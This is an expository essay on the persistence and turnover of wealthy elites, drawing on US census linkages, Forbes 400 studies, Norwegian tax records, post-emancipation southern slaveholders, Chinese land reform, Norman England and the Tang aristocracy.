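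Each check addresses only one or two kinds of error, so the true rate could be lower than any figure in the table. Home values are also a crude guide to wealth in the 1930s. A rich family that sold its house and moved into a rented apartment would have no home value in the next census. This may help explain why 43 percent of people who started between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles ended up in the bottom 90 percent, an implausibly steep fall for so many fortunes.

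Kalsi and Ward found a similar rate in modern data. In the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, 70 percent of the people in the top 1 percent by wealth in 2011 were no longer in it by 2021, and the result was much the same for housing wealth. But the estimate is imprecise because the survey includes few very rich people, and people misjudge their wealth in surveys too.

Blanchet (2022), in *Uncovering the Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution*, estimated wealth mobility in the United States since 1962 without following individuals. When everyone at a certain level of wealth saves more, that part of the distribution shifts upwards, and when some gain while others lose, it spreads out and becomes flatter. Blanchet measured both changes over time and inferred from them that mobility was high, similar to what two household surveys and the *Forbes* list show. False links between records cannot explain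 this result, because the method uses no links. The estimate does depend on how well the model describes changes in wealth.

### The grandchildren of the rich

Kalsi and Ward also linked people in the 1930 and 1940 censuses to their grandfathers' property between 1850 and 1870. Of those with a grandfather in the top 1 percent, 93 percent were not in the top 1 percent themselves. The share was still 87 percent for people whose grandfathers had both been in the top 1 percent, and it was 92 percent when Kalsi and Ward used only links from family trees.

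Seven percent is still about seven times what chance alone would produce, and the advantage rose steeply with the grandfather's wealth. The share of people who reached the top 1 percent was 1.9 percent for those whose grandfather was at the 90th percentile, 3.7 percent for those whose grandfather was at the 98th, and 13.5 percent for those whose grandfather was among the richest one in 2,000. More than a quarter of the grandchildren of the top 0.1 percent had a college degree, four times the average.

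The war had a modest effect on these figures. More than 95 percent of the grandchildren of the richest men in the Deep South were outside the top 1 percent, compared with 84 percent in Massachusetts, where rich families were most likely to keep their position. Two generations of ordinary economic life, followed by the Depression, had therefore displaced most rich families even in a state where no battles took place.

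Dividing estates among heirs seems to explain less of this than simple arithmetic would suggest. Grandchildren from larger families were slightly less likely to reach the top 1 percent, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Living in a large city or having a parent in a well-paid occupation was a better predictor than family size. Kalsi and Ward warn that these are correlations, and the censuses do not show how parents divided their property.

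### The Forbes 400 since 1982

A place in the top 1 percent requires much less than a great fortune. The *Forbes* list, published every year since 1982, covers only the 400 richest Americans, or about one household in 300,000. Its reporters estimate each fortune from company filings, court records, property holdings and whatever debts they can find.

Fewer than 10 percent of the households on the 1983 list were still there in 2017, according to Gomez. At a steady rate, about half of the remaining households would have left each decade. The United States had no revolution, invasion or general confiscation in those 34 years. Zheng (2021) reports that about 10 percent of members drop off every year, which would remove about 65 percent in a decade if nobody came back. Some do come back. Nearly a fifth of the 1,488 people listed between 1982 and 2013 dropped off at least twice, according to *The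 enduring importance of family wealth* (Korom, Lutter and Beckert, 2017).

Of the 400 people on the 1982 list, 15 percent eventually dropped off because they died. Turnover is therefore lower when counted by family instead of by individual, but it is still high, since only 20 percent of the people on the 1982 list had family on the 2018 list.

### Incumbents and newcomers

During these decades, the richest households' share of American wealth rose quickly. Gomez wanted to know how much of the rise came from people who were already rich. The formula given earlier, μ + ½(ζ − 1)ν², separates the average growth of incumbents' fortunes from the contribution of displacement. Gomez could also measure the two parts directly from a list of names.

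In a hypothetical list of four people, with fortunes measured in thousandths of national wealth, the members start with 8, 6, 4 and 2, a total of 20. Later they have 9, 6, 5 and 1, and an outsider whose fortune has grown from 1 to 4 replaces the last of them. The new list is 9, 6, 5 and 4, a total of 24, so the top share has grown by 20 percent. The original four, including the one who dropped off, went from 20 to 21, a gain of 5 percent. The other 15 percentage points come from replacing a fortune of 1 with a fortune of 4.

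Gomez applied this method to the top group that contained 400 households in 2017. Its share of national wealth grew by 3.9 percent a year from 1983. Growth in incumbents' fortunes contributed 1.9 points and displacement 2.3, while deaths and population growth subtracted 0.3. The formula gives a similar figure for displacement, about 2.0 points, using the measured spread of growth rates among these households, 27 percent a year. In the published version, Gomez again attributes half of the rise in top wealth inequality to people entering and leaving the group.

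Errors by *Forbes* could also create false turnover here. If the magazine overestimated a fortune one year and corrected it the next, the owner would seem to rise and then fall. Gomez removed the exits that the magazine attributed to an inflated earlier estimate, which were less than 5 percent of the total. Among the remaining households, those with a large gain one year were no more likely to have a loss the next, which suggests that such corrections were rare.

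Many of the newcomers seem to have been successful competitors. Their companies filed twice as many patents as those of the households already on the list. Using the formula, Gomez attributed 1.6 points of displacement a year to differences between owners in the same industry and only 0.4 to the rise and fall of whole industries, such as software and oil. Peaceful turnover evidently came mainly from the changing fortunes of individual firms, though luck may explain much of those changes.

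No comparable lists exist for the world wars, so Gomez estimated displacement in those years from how much of their wealth the rich held in shares and how widely returns varied between companies. By this estimate, displacement in the top 0.01 percent rose to a peak in the Great Depression, fell to its lowest point in 1945, and reached its maximum in the technology boom of the late 1990s. The Second World War may therefore have kept the American rich in their places. However, the estimate captures only movements in share prices, so it would miss a confiscation. It also describes the United States, whose factories survived the war.

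### Slower turnover, and the advantage of heirs

Turnover also varies in peacetime. Displacement fell from about 3 percent a year between 1983 and 1993 to about 1.4 percent between 2005 and 2016. Gomez attributes half of the decline to a narrower spread of growth rates, since company returns had become more alike. The other half came from greater inequality at the top, which left challengers further behind the people they had to overtake.

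Fernholz and Hagler (2024), in *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400*, found a similar decline in mobility among families. They combined parents, children and spouses into dynasties so that a death followed by an inheritance would not count as turnover. They then ranked the 200 richest dynasties by wealth per listed member and compared rankings five years apart. The correlation between the rankings rose from about 0.55 in the late 1980s to above 0.7 after 2010, where 1 would mean that the order had not changed. The number of new families entering the top 50 and the top 100 also fell sharply.

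Fernholz and Hagler mention two other possible reasons for the decline. More members may have died in the early years, and the list may have become more reliable, which would have removed some turnover that came only from errors. Their data end in 2020, Gomez's in 2017 and those of Korom and colleagues in 2013, so none of these studies can show whether more recent AI fortunes have increased turnover again.

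Korom and colleagues estimate that heirs had about a 40 percent lower risk of dropping off the list each year than self-made members of the same age and wealth in the same line of business. Having relatives on the list generally lowered the risk further. Heirs tended to slip gradually down the ranking, while self-made members more often rose or dropped off.

Yet the share of heirs on the list fell from 58 percent in 1982 to 33 percent in 2013. It could fall even though heirs were less likely to leave the list than self-made members, because most newcomers were self-made. Suppose a list of 400 has 232 heirs, of whom 6 percent leave each year, and 168 self-made members, of whom 10 percent leave. About 31 places become free. If four-fifths of the newcomers are self-made, they take about 25 places and heirs take 6. Since 14 heirs have left, the number of heirs falls by 8 in one year.

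Korom and colleagues attribute the heirs' staying power mainly to family control of companies and to expert financial advice. Neither requires the heirs to be unusually good at saving or investing. *Forbes* may undercount heirs, because its reporters can value a founder's stake in one company more easily than an old fortune spread over many assets.

### Norway's tax records

Norway's data are better than those in the old American censuses or *Forbes*. The country taxes wealth, and its banks and employers report directly to the tax authorities, so officials know what almost every household owns. *Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy?* (Ozkan, Hubmer and colleagues, 2023) uses these records to follow households from 1993 to 2015. It ranks people within their own age group and averages wealth over two years to reduce the effect of brief fluctuations.

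The table shows where people who were rich at 25 to 29 stood about twenty years later, in percent.

| Starting position | Top 0.1% | Rest of top 1% | 75th to 99th percentile | Below 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 23.9 | 37.6 | 33.4 | 5.1 |
| Rest of top 1% | 1.1 | 10.9 | 62.6 | 25.3 |

Three-quarters of the richest young people lost their place in the top 0.1 percent, but more than 60 percent were still in the top 1 percent and very few had dropped to an ordinary position. People who started just below them were much less secure. Older people moved less than the young. Of those in the top 0.1 percent at ages 50 to 54, more than 80 percent were still in the top 1 percent at the end of the period.

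Kalsi and Ward cite the Norwegian study to support their own results, because its figures imply that only 17 percent of the young top 1 percent stayed there. But a 27-year-old can be in the top 1 percent of their age group with a fairly modest fortune, and many of their peers will overtake them by building businesses and careers. The very richest are a better comparison, and among them the two countries differ greatly. In the American censuses, fewer than 40 percent of the top 0.1 percent were still in the top 1 percent after only ten years. Even in the relatively stable 1850s, the figure was about 55 percent.

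Some of this difference may be real, since Norway's economy was calmer in the 1990s and 2000s than the American economy was in the 1850s or 1930s. But the Norwegian records also have far fewer of the errors that create false exits. The census figures therefore probably overstate how many rich Americans lost their places in peacetime, which makes the evidence for the strong claim about violence look weaker than it is.

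Hubmer, Halvorsen and colleagues (2024) extended the data to 2019 in a January 2026 revision of *Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy?* and studied how people had reached the top. They found that a quarter of the top 0.1 percent aged 50 to 54 had already been in that group in their mid-twenties, while another quarter had started with debts larger than their assets. To explain the wealth gap between the top 0.1 percent and households in the middle, they replaced the rich households' saving rates, returns, inheritances and earnings with those of the middle households, one at a time and in every possible order. Higher saving accounted for 39 percent of the gap, inheritance for 33 percent, higher returns for 25 percent and higher earnings for 3 percent.

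These results are consistent with selection, since people who save more and earn higher returns end up richer. They are weaker evidence for lasting differences in ability or thrift. The economists started from people who had reached the top, and many of those must have had good luck with their investments. The saving rate also treats unrealised gains as income, so an owner whose company keeps its profits counts as saving a lot without spending any less. Hubmer and colleagues do find that households that were already rich later saved more and earned higher returns, which earlier luck cannot fully explain. But that may be scale dependence, an effect of being rich, rather than selection.

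### Leaving the list without losing the fortune

Someone who drops off a rich list may still be very rich. In 2013 Manoj Bhargava, who created the drink 5-Hour Energy, dropped off the *Forbes* list after the magazine cut its estimate of his wealth from $1.5 billion to $800 million. Others drop off because richer people overtake them. Korom and colleagues found that when the average fortune on the list grew by 1 percent, a member's risk of dropping off that year rose by about 2 percent.

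Families can also disappear from the list by spreading their wealth among more people. The du Ponts, whose fortune came from a gunpowder works founded in 1802, had 30 members on the list in 1982 and none by the late 1990s. Korom and colleagues note that the old families generally increased their holdings in this period, so the du Ponts' absence doesn't show that they lost their wealth. The fortune of the Hearsts, a publishing family, grew from $800 million in 1982 to $10.1 billion in 2006.

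A family can also keep its fortune without keeping control of the company. When Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, died in 2011, his widow, Laurene Powell Jobs, inherited his fortune and took his place on the list. His death therefore changed nothing in the family rankings of Fernholz and Hagler. But Powell Jobs did not succeed him as chief executive.

More often, owners lose their rank but keep control. Gomez found that fortunes on the list rose and fell closely with the share prices of individual companies, as if each household had divided its wealth among about five unrelated firms. A founder whose shares lose 60 percent of their value may drop off the list while keeping all their shares and votes. An owner who sells the whole company at the top of the market keeps a high place on the list but gives up control of the company. The Norwegian rich are even more closely tied to their firms,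 since private businesses make up about 80 percent of the assets of the top 0.1 percent by their mid-forties.

Exit rates from rich lists therefore probably exaggerate how often owners lose control in peacetime. In the 1860s, by contrast, emancipation took away southern planters' wealth in enslaved people and, at the same time, their legal power to command them.

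## Families after expropriation and defeat

A planter who dropped out of the top 1 percent in the 1860s counts as one exit, whatever happened to his children. Economists have closely studied whether such losses lasted across generations in two groups, white southerners who lost their slaves at emancipation and Chinese landlords who lost their land around the time of the Communist victory of 1949. By 1940 the slaveholders' grandsons were doing about as well as the grandsons of other rich southerners, and by 2010 the landlords' grandchildren were earning more than their neighbours. Neither result means that the families had returned to the top 1 percent.

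### Equally rich southerners with different property

Between 1860 and 1870, the wealth of white southern households fell by 38 percent at the median and 75 percent at the 90th percentile, according to a draft of *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* by Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2019). Emancipation was only one of the causes; land prices also fell by 60 percent in the Deep South. In the published version, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021) isolated the loss of slave wealth by comparing households that had been equally rich in 1860 but had owned different numbers of slaves. Emancipation took far more from a man with $20,000 mostly in slaves than from one with $20,000 mostly in land and buildings, though both suffered from the war.

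The 1860 census listed slaveholders on a separate schedule, often with only an initial for the first name, so many entries cannot be matched to a household. For their main test, the economists therefore used surnames to identify likely slaveholders. They counted a surname as slaveholding if people with that name owned more slaves, on average, than was typical for the county. A Barksdale, for example, was more likely to have been a large slaveholder than a Bentley. They then compared households with and without such surnames within the same percentile of wealth, following about 200,000 household heads to 1870 and 350,000 of their sons to 1900.

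Households with slaveholding surnames gained more wealth in the 1850s, when slave prices doubled, than others that had started out equally rich, and lost more in the 1860s. At the 95th percentile, they ended the 1860s with about 15 percent less wealth than comparable households. This difference understates the effect of emancipation because surnames identify slaveholders only roughly. Ager and colleagues estimate that about 80 percent of the households with slaveholding surnames at this wealth level owned slaves, against 40 percent of the others. If a 40-point gap in slave ownership produced a 15 percent difference in wealth, a 100-point gap would produce a difference of about 38 percent.

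A second test used only men whom the economists could find by name on the slave schedule. Those who had owned 18 or more slaves had 20 percent less wealth in 1870 than men who had been equally rich before the war but had owned just one.

These losses reduced people's wealth more than their rank. Households with slaveholding surnames fell by at most two percentiles relative to comparable households, and above the 95th percentile the extra loss did not change their rank. This is compatible with the collapse of the southern top 1 percent in the same decade, because other rich southerners had also fallen in the national ranking and the comparison leaves out any losses the two groups shared.

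### The sons in 1900 and the grandsons in 1940

The published study found that the sons had almost entirely recovered by 1900 and that the grandsons had fully caught up with their counterparts by 1940. The 2019 draft made stronger claims, but the published wording is safer to rely on. In the draft, sons from the richest slaveholding families had overtaken their counterparts, and grandsons were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to have attended high school and 2 to 5 points more likely to hold a white-collar job, though they earned no more in wages.

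Ordinary mobility would have closed part of the gap in any case. In the studies that Ager and colleagues cite, a father who is 10 percent richer typically has a son who is about 3 percent richer. At that rate, a 38 percent loss among the fathers would shrink to a gap of about 13 percent among the sons and 4 percent among the grandsons. The grandsons' convergence is therefore close to what ordinary mobility would produce. The sons' recovery is more surprising, because they closed nearly the whole gap in one generation even though emancipation had wiped out much of the collateral for southern credit.

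The evidence on slaveholders' sons is weaker than the evidence on their fathers, because the 1900 census has no property values. The economists instead gave each son a figure based on his occupation and where he lived. For a farmer, it was the median wealth of farmers in the same county in 1870, so two farmers in one county received the same figure even if one had 50 acres and the other had 5,000. The measure does pick up the fathers' losses when applied to 1870. But it can only show that the sons had occupations as good as those of comparable men, in places that were just as prosperous, and not that they had rebuilt great fortunes.

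The sons were also catching up with other southerners, who had themselves fallen behind northerners. In 1870, even rich southerners who were unlikely to have owned slaves had at least 50 percent less wealth than northerners who had been equally rich in 1860. About a quarter of that gap remained among the sons in 1900, and a tenth among the grandsons in 1940. Ager and colleagues attribute this to the slow growth of southern farming and industry after the war. A family could therefore recover completely by southern standards and still be well below its old national position.

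Studies of other sudden changes in wealth have had mixed results. In 1832 the state of Georgia gave away land by lottery, and the economists Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie found that the winners did not pass their gains on to later generations. In Britain's Cape Colony, by contrast, the sons of slaveholders who received less compensation at abolition died younger.

### Why the sons recovered

Most southern landowners kept their land. Northern politicians had talked of breaking up the large estates, but the chance had passed by 1866. But keeping land cannot by itself explain the sons' recovery, because the comparison families had owned even more.

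Ager and colleagues considered whether slaveholders had been more talented and passed this on to their sons. The results did not change when they compared only people with the same surname, which controls for ability shared within extended families but not for differences between cousins. They also looked at southern towns, where the comparison families often owned shops or factories and presumably had as much business sense. Slaveholding families in towns ended up with as much as 35 percent less wealth than the comparison families, but their sons caught up too.

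Experience in controlling farm labour does not seem to explain the recovery either, because sons also recovered in counties that grew little cotton and in families that had owned few slaves. Slaveholders did not have noticeably fewer children after the war, so the recovery does not seem to come from dividing estates among fewer heirs.

According to the published study, marriage and family connections "may have aided" the recovery. The economists couldn't observe the parents of the sons' wives directly, so they estimated the parents' wealth from that of men who had daughters with the same first name, birthplace and age in 1860 or 1870. By this measure, slaveholders' sons married into families that had been 5 to 10 percent richer before the war than the families of comparable men's wives, and that were still as rich or slightly richer in 1870. First names are a very indirect way to identify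 a father-in-law, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Historians have found more concrete examples. In North Carolina, more than 60 percent of the owners of the new textile mills came from prominent planter or farming families. In Greene County, Georgia, Edward Copelan, whose family had lost its slaves and much of its wealth, took a job as a clerk and later became a successful merchant.

Historians have long disagreed about how many of the South's industrialists after the Civil War came from slaveholding families. C. Vann Woodward thought that the war had stripped the southern ruling class of its economic foundations. He cited a study of 254 industrialists which concluded that about 80 percent of the newly wealthy came from families that had not owned slaves. But 79 percent of white southern households had owned none in 1860. By this count, slaveholders' sons were about as common among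 the new industrialists as among white southerners in general. Their families' former wealth gave them no visible advantage, though they were not shut out of industry either.

Jonathan Wiener followed the richest planter families in five Alabama counties. *Amnesty Policy and Elite Persistence in the Postbellum South* (Poulos 2021) reports his finding that 43 percent of them stayed in the local elite through the decade of the Civil War, only slightly fewer than the 47 percent who had done so in the 1850s. Wiener defined the elite by real estate alone, so a planter who lost every slave but kept his fields did not count as having fallen. He also compared planters only with their neighbours, most of whom had suffered from the same collapse in land prices.

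### The 20,000-dollar limit

Poulos studied a smaller shock aimed at the southern rich. In May 1865 President Andrew Johnson offered amnesty to most former Confederates who swore loyalty to the Union, but he excluded anyone with taxable property worth more than $20,000. People above the limit had to ask for an individual pardon. Until they received one, they could not vote, hold office or reclaim land they had abandoned or the government had confiscated. The exclusion lasted nearly three years.

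With a fixed limit, researchers can compare people just above it with people just below it. A man with $20,500 was probably much like a man with $19,500, except that he did not receive amnesty. If their later careers differed sharply, the exclusion is the most likely reason. Poulos made this comparison for white delegates to the conventions that rewrote the southern states' constitutions from 1867 to 1869, and for a larger group of slaveholders from four Deep South states.

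Delegates just above the limit were 79 percentage points less likely to hold office afterwards. The margin of error runs from 30 to 135 points, though a probability cannot change by more than 100. The exclusion probably did reduce officeholding, but the study cannot show by how much. The delegates were also an unusual group, since all of them had won a seat at a convention.

For the larger group, Poulos found no clear effect on wealth in 1870. Slaveholders just above the limit had an estimated $14,000 more than those just below it, but the true difference could be anywhere from $12,700 less to $38,900 more. Poulos reads the result as a sign that the old elite kept its economic position, but the range also includes losses that could have ruined a man at the limit. He had owned about $20,000 before the war, often much of it in slaves, and a further loss of $12,700 could have taken nearly everything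 he had left.

The policy was mild. Johnson approved almost every application for a pardon, and by 1867 the government had returned all of the 430,140 acres it had seized under the main confiscation law. But the results on officeholding suggest that rich southerners could lose political power separately from their wealth. Poulos mentions a similar change in South Carolina, where nearly two-thirds of legislators were planters or farmers in 1850 and 1860, and two-thirds were lawyers after the war.

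### Chinese landlords and their grandchildren

Chinese landlords lost much more than the planters did, because the Communists took the land itself and then tried to stop the landlords' children from getting ahead by other means. *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) used local archives and a national survey to follow three generations of rural families.

In China's land reform of 1947 to 1953, local committees first labelled every rural household as landlord, rich peasant, middle peasant, poor peasant or hired labourer, mainly according to how much land it had. They then took land and tools from the landlords and rich peasants, about 6 percent of the rural population, and gave them to the rest. Children inherited their father's label, and officials used it for decades to decide who could study or get a good job. During the Cultural Revolution, which began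 in 1966, the government closed most senior high schools and universities, and those that reopened chose students largely by class label.

The economists measured how much land changed hands using figures from the published histories of 639 counties. They summarised each county's land distribution with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. The average fell from 0.5 before the reform to about 0.1 afterwards. In about two-thirds of the counties, landlords ended up with slightly less land per head than poor peasants.

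The survey, which began in 2010, asked people what label their family had received, so the economists could compare the descendants of landlords and rich peasants with other people of the same age in the same county.

| Generation | Land | Schooling | Earnings in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandparents, born before 1940 | Landlords had about six times as much as poor peasants before the reform | Well ahead | – |
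| Parents, born 1940–1965 | No advantage after the reform | Level or behind | 18% lower |
| Children, born 1966–1990 | No private ownership | 0.75 years more | 16% higher |

The first version, *Persistence through Revolutions* (2020), put the grandchildren's advantage at 17 percent, so the estimate has barely changed. The grandchildren's advantage is almost three-quarters as large as that of people from households with a Communist Party member.

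The second generation's disadvantage became a lead in the third, which is stronger evidence of family persistence than the southern results. Ordinary mobility can shrink a disadvantage towards zero, as it would have done for the planters' grandsons, but it cannot turn one into a lead. Something that helps people earn money must have survived in these families while the state was suppressing its effects.

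The families had not been especially rich, however. Landlord households averaged about six acres of land per person, and many worked in the fields themselves. Alesina and colleagues compare them to well-off farmers rather than plantation owners. China's greatest fortunes belonged to urban families, some of whom fled to Hong Kong or Taiwan with part of their assets. The study covers only people still living in rural counties on the mainland, so it provides little evidence about what happened to the country's richest owners.

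### What the land reform could not take

Hidden wealth probably does not explain the grandchildren's success. Landlords' children were more likely than others to go hungry in the famine of 1959 to 1961, which they could presumably have avoided if their parents had kept much wealth. By then the state had abolished private ownership of land, and it did not return confiscated property in the countryside after the reforms of 1978. The grandchildren also received no more money from relatives elsewhere than other people did, and they were no more likely to move away.

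The economists also checked whether killings had left only the most capable landlord families alive. Most landlords and rich peasants survived, and violence was no more common in counties where land had been distributed very unequally.

The evidence points instead to what parents taught their children. The landlords' children read better than other people of their generation, even though they had no more schooling. The grandchildren were more likely to say that hard work determines success, and they worked about 235 more hours a year. For a 2,000-hour working year, that would be 12 percent more work, which might account for much of a 16 percent gap in income.

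When Alesina and colleagues compared only people with similar values and attitudes, the income gap shrank by three-quarters. The values may not have caused the gap, since people who have done well may be readier to believe that effort pays. But the difference in attitudes also appeared among teenagers who had not yet started work. It was largest among adults who lived with their parents and almost absent among those whose parents had died, which a purely genetic cause would not easily explain. These comparisons rest on few people. If landlords' and rich peasants' descendants made up about 5 percent of the youngest generation, as they did of the whole rural sample, that generation included only around 500 of them.

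Kinship also seems to have mattered. Descendants of the old elite still tended to marry one another, and their income advantage was about 31 percent larger in counties where clans were notably stronger than average, measured by how many people shared a few surnames. Families of Communist Party members gained nothing from strong clans.

Confiscation is a rough test of selection, because habits that come only from being rich should disappear along with the money. In China the habit of hard work seems to have survived, which supports selection. The southern evidence supports it less well, because slaveholders' sons recovered even where their families had probably been no more capable than the comparison families. Their connections to other rich families may explain their success better than their own traits do. Even in China, the surviving advantage was a modest difference in income, which would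 take a very long time to recreate the gap between a landlord and a labourer.

### Other upheavals

A similar recovery followed the fall of China's Ming dynasty in 1644. *People versus Places* (Shiue and Keller, 2025), which uses family genealogies from central China, finds that elite families lost influence immediately but that their descendants regained elite status under the Qing, who ruled until 1911. The places that suffered the most destruction did not recover in the same way, and families there turned more towards careers in the civil service. Entry was by examination, so a family could still use its learning under the new regime even if it had lost its property.

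According to Alesina and colleagues, Eric Hanley and Donald Treiman found the same pattern in Eastern Europe, and Catherine Guirkinger and colleagues found it in Kyrgyzstan. In both regions the old elite's descendants had obtained good schooling and jobs under communism, so their later success is less surprising than that of the Chinese landlords' grandchildren. Poles forced to move after the Second World War also shifted their spending towards education, which nobody could take from them.

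Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti found that some family advantage in Florence lasted from 1427 to 2011, through several changes of government. They attributed much of this to inheritance. At least some families must therefore have kept their property, so Florence is a poor guide to what happens after a complete confiscation.

All of these studies depend on families that survived and stayed together. Alesina and colleagues suspect that the Chinese elite would not have recovered if the revolutionaries had killed most of its members or kept up the repression for more than one generation. The samples also leave out some of the worst outcomes. A landlord whose only son died in the famine has no grandchildren to survey, and the southern study could follow only men who lived through the war.

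### Regained status and regained control

These recoveries can be consistent with the high turnover that Kalsi and Ward found among the grandchildren of the richest Americans because, as Kalsi and Ward explain, the two kinds of study measure different things. Studies of war and revolution usually start with an elite and measure whether its descendants are better off than average, or in the top quarter, not how many are in the top 1 percent.

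A group can have a clear advantage in income and still have few members among the richest. Suppose the logarithms of incomes follow a bell curve, and about one person in six earns more than 2.2 times the median. If everyone in a favoured group earns 16 percent more than they otherwise would, their chance of being in the top 1 percent rises from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent, so more than 98 percent of them are still outside it.

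Alesina and colleagues infer from the income gap that someone in China whose grandparents were in the top tenth has a 14.5 percent chance of being there too, compared with 10 percent if grandparents made no difference. Assuming that mobility is the same in each generation, they put the figure at 14.1 percent for the United States and 11.1 percent for Canada. On these estimates, two revolutions did not leave China with more mobility than capitalist countries that had no such revolution. But more than 85 percent of the old elite's grandchildren would be outside the top tenth.

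A landlord who lost his land in 1950 counts as an owner displaced by violence, even if his granddaughter later earned a good salary. Her success means that the family did not stay poor, but it does not reduce the number of exits that the revolution caused.

Descendants who become very rich may own different kinds of property from what their families lost. Huang Guangyu's grandfather was a rich landlord in Guangdong who lost his land and other assets in the revolution. Huang's father made a meagre living by extracting persimmon oil, and Huang collected rubbish as a child. In 1987 he founded the electronics retailer GOME, which made him one of the richest men in China. None of his fortune came from his grandfather's estate. Farmland in China remains in public or collective ownership, so landlords' heirs could not have recovered their families' land.

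Southern planters came closer to regaining control, because they kept their land and could still influence the law. State legislatures gave landowners a prior claim on what their tenants owed and passed vagrancy laws to stop freed workers from leaving. But planters could not restore the old system, because freed people refused to work in supervised gangs and moved in search of better terms. Ager and colleagues conclude that employers had to offer freed people more than slaveholders had spent on feeding and housing slaves. In the five main cotton states, the share of land in farms of 500 acres or more fell from a third in 1860 to 11 percent in 1870, partly because planters divided their estates among tenants. Many planters still owned this land but no longer directed the daily work on it.

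## Ruling classes that were replaced outright

Few English nobles still owned their land after the Norman Conquest of 1066, and almost no Russian landlords did after 1917, whereas most southern planters kept theirs after the American Civil War. Cases like England and Russia are the most striking evidence that violence brings down the rich, because one group lost nearly everything within a few years and another took its place. But the new rulers differed in what they took and in whether they kept it. In England most of the land went to about 150 people, while in Russia it went to millions of peasants.

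### England after 1066

Duke William of Normandy won the English crown in 1066 and spent the next few years putting down revolts. He confiscated the land of the English nobles who had resisted him and gave much of it to his followers. According to *The Transfer of Title*, an essay on the period, the native ruling class had been almost completely dispossessed by 1075.

Historians can measure the result because William's officials compiled Domesday Book in 1086, a survey of who held each property in most of England in that year and in 1066. Baxter and Lewis (2019), in *Domesday Book and the transformation of English landed society, 1066–86*, have tried to identify these landholders. The survey lists about 29,000 properties under only some 1,800 names, so one name often covers many people. Baxter and Lewis decide whether two entries refer to the same man by considering how rare the name is,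 how close together the properties lie and who held them afterwards.

According to a draft article, 47 people held 45 percent of England's landed wealth in 1066, measured by the yearly value of their estates. Twenty years later, the remaining English landholders together held about 8 percent.

| English landholders in 1086 | Number | Yearly value (£) | Share of landed wealth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
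| Lay lords holding directly from the king | 44 | 1,515 | 2.0 |
| Bishops, abbots and other clergy | 15 | 2,335 | 3.0 |
| Minor servants of the king | 376 | 886 | 1.2 |
| Tenants of other lords | 1,177 | 1,498 | 2.0 |
| Total | 1,612 | 6,234 | 8.1 |

Baxter and Lewis count as English anyone who had lived in England before the conquest, including Osbern fitzOsbern, the bishop of Exeter, who was a Norman and William's cousin. Without the clergy, who held most of their land through church offices, the English share is about 5 percent. The historian Hugh Thomas had earlier estimated it at 4 percent.

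William kept a large part of the land for himself. The royal estates brought in £8,230 a year in 1066 and £16,273 in 1086. The king and the five richest lords, two of whom were his half-brothers, controlled 38 percent of all landed wealth. Lords gained estates in ways that had little to do with skill at running them. Those who witnessed William's charters most often tended to be the richest, which suggests that he rewarded people for being close to him. The historian Robin Fleming thinks many lords also seized land without permission.

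The Normans redistributed English estates rather than simply taking them over intact. Only 26 lords got half or more of their land from a single English predecessor. The estates of one rich landowner, Eadric of Laxfield, were divided among five lords.

The conquest replaced nearly all the great lay landowners, but it did not make England more equal. The largest estates apart from the king's were smaller in 1086 than in 1066, while lords of middling wealth had gained. The number of landholders with £1 a year or less fell from about 34,000 to 3,200. Most of the peasants who dropped out of this group were still farming, but the 1086 survey no longer counted them as landholders, presumably because they had lost status. Baxter and Lewis conclude that the rich suddenly became richer and the poor poorer.

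### The great families of Tang China

The Tang dynasty ruled China from 618 to 907, and for much of that time old aristocratic families supplied many of its ministers. By 960, when the Song dynasty took power, they had almost entirely disappeared. In *The Destruction of the Medieval Chinese Aristocracy* (2014), the historian Nicolas Tackett argues that most of them died in the violence that began when a rebel army under Huang Chao captured the capital in the 880s.

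Tackett's main source is the epitaphs that rich families had carved in stone and buried with their dead. An epitaph usually lists a man's ancestors and the offices he held. As Skaff (2015) explains in a review of the book, Tackett collected 2,231 epitaphs from the years 800 to 880 and added about 25,000 people who appear in other historical records.

These families depended more on government posts than on distant estates. Few still had land in their ancestral homes, and most lived in or between the two capitals, Chang'an and Luoyang. In another review, Mazanec (2015) reports that 79 percent of chief ministers in the ninth century and 89 percent of the ministers in charge of appointments had ties to the capital's network of intermarried families. High officials could nominate their sons and grandsons for posts, and a candidate with the right relatives had a better chance in the civil service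 examinations.

The same arrangement left the families very vulnerable, because their homes, relatives and source of income were all in one region. Huang Chao's forces sacked Luoyang, occupied Chang'an and killed a large part of the elite. The survivors had lost the connections that used to get them appointed. Provincial families allied with regional warlords took over, and one of them, the Zhao, later founded the Song dynasty. Some aristocrats survived further south, but *Aristocratic Families in the Jianghuai Region during the Tang-Song Interregnum* (Ng, 2023) finds that they played no evident political or cultural role under the region's tenth-century kingdoms.

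Archaeologists have found only 9 epitaphs from the two capitals for the 880s, the decade that matters most, compared with 195 for the 860s and 147 for the 870s. Tackett suggests, plausibly, that people who were fleeing or ruined could not pay for carved stones. But the shortage means that his account of the killing relies on chronicles and poems. Mazanec considers this the weakest part of the argument, though he accepts the conclusion.

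Many of the great families may also have declined before Huang Chao arrived. Skaff points out that three-fifths of the clans on one earlier list of great families, and three-quarters of those on another, do not appear in Tackett's ninth-century data. Some may have left epitaphs that nobody has found, and an earlier rebellion, in the 750s, may have ruined others. Tackett assumes that the missing clans had dropped out of the upper classes.

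*Social mobility in the Tang Dynasty as the Imperial Examination rose* (Wen, Wang and Hout, 2024) is the strongest challenge to Tackett. Wen and colleagues used 2,636 epitaphs of men from the whole dynasty to estimate how much aristocratic descent helped a man's career, comparing men whose fathers had held the same rank. Among men who died before 690, descent from a prominent branch of a great clan added about two points on a scale of office from 0 to 19. Among those who died later, it made no measurable difference, while passing the imperial examination added about two points. Wen and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated the aristocrats' success by starting with top officials and counting how many were aristocrats, which leaves out the aristocrats who never reached high office.

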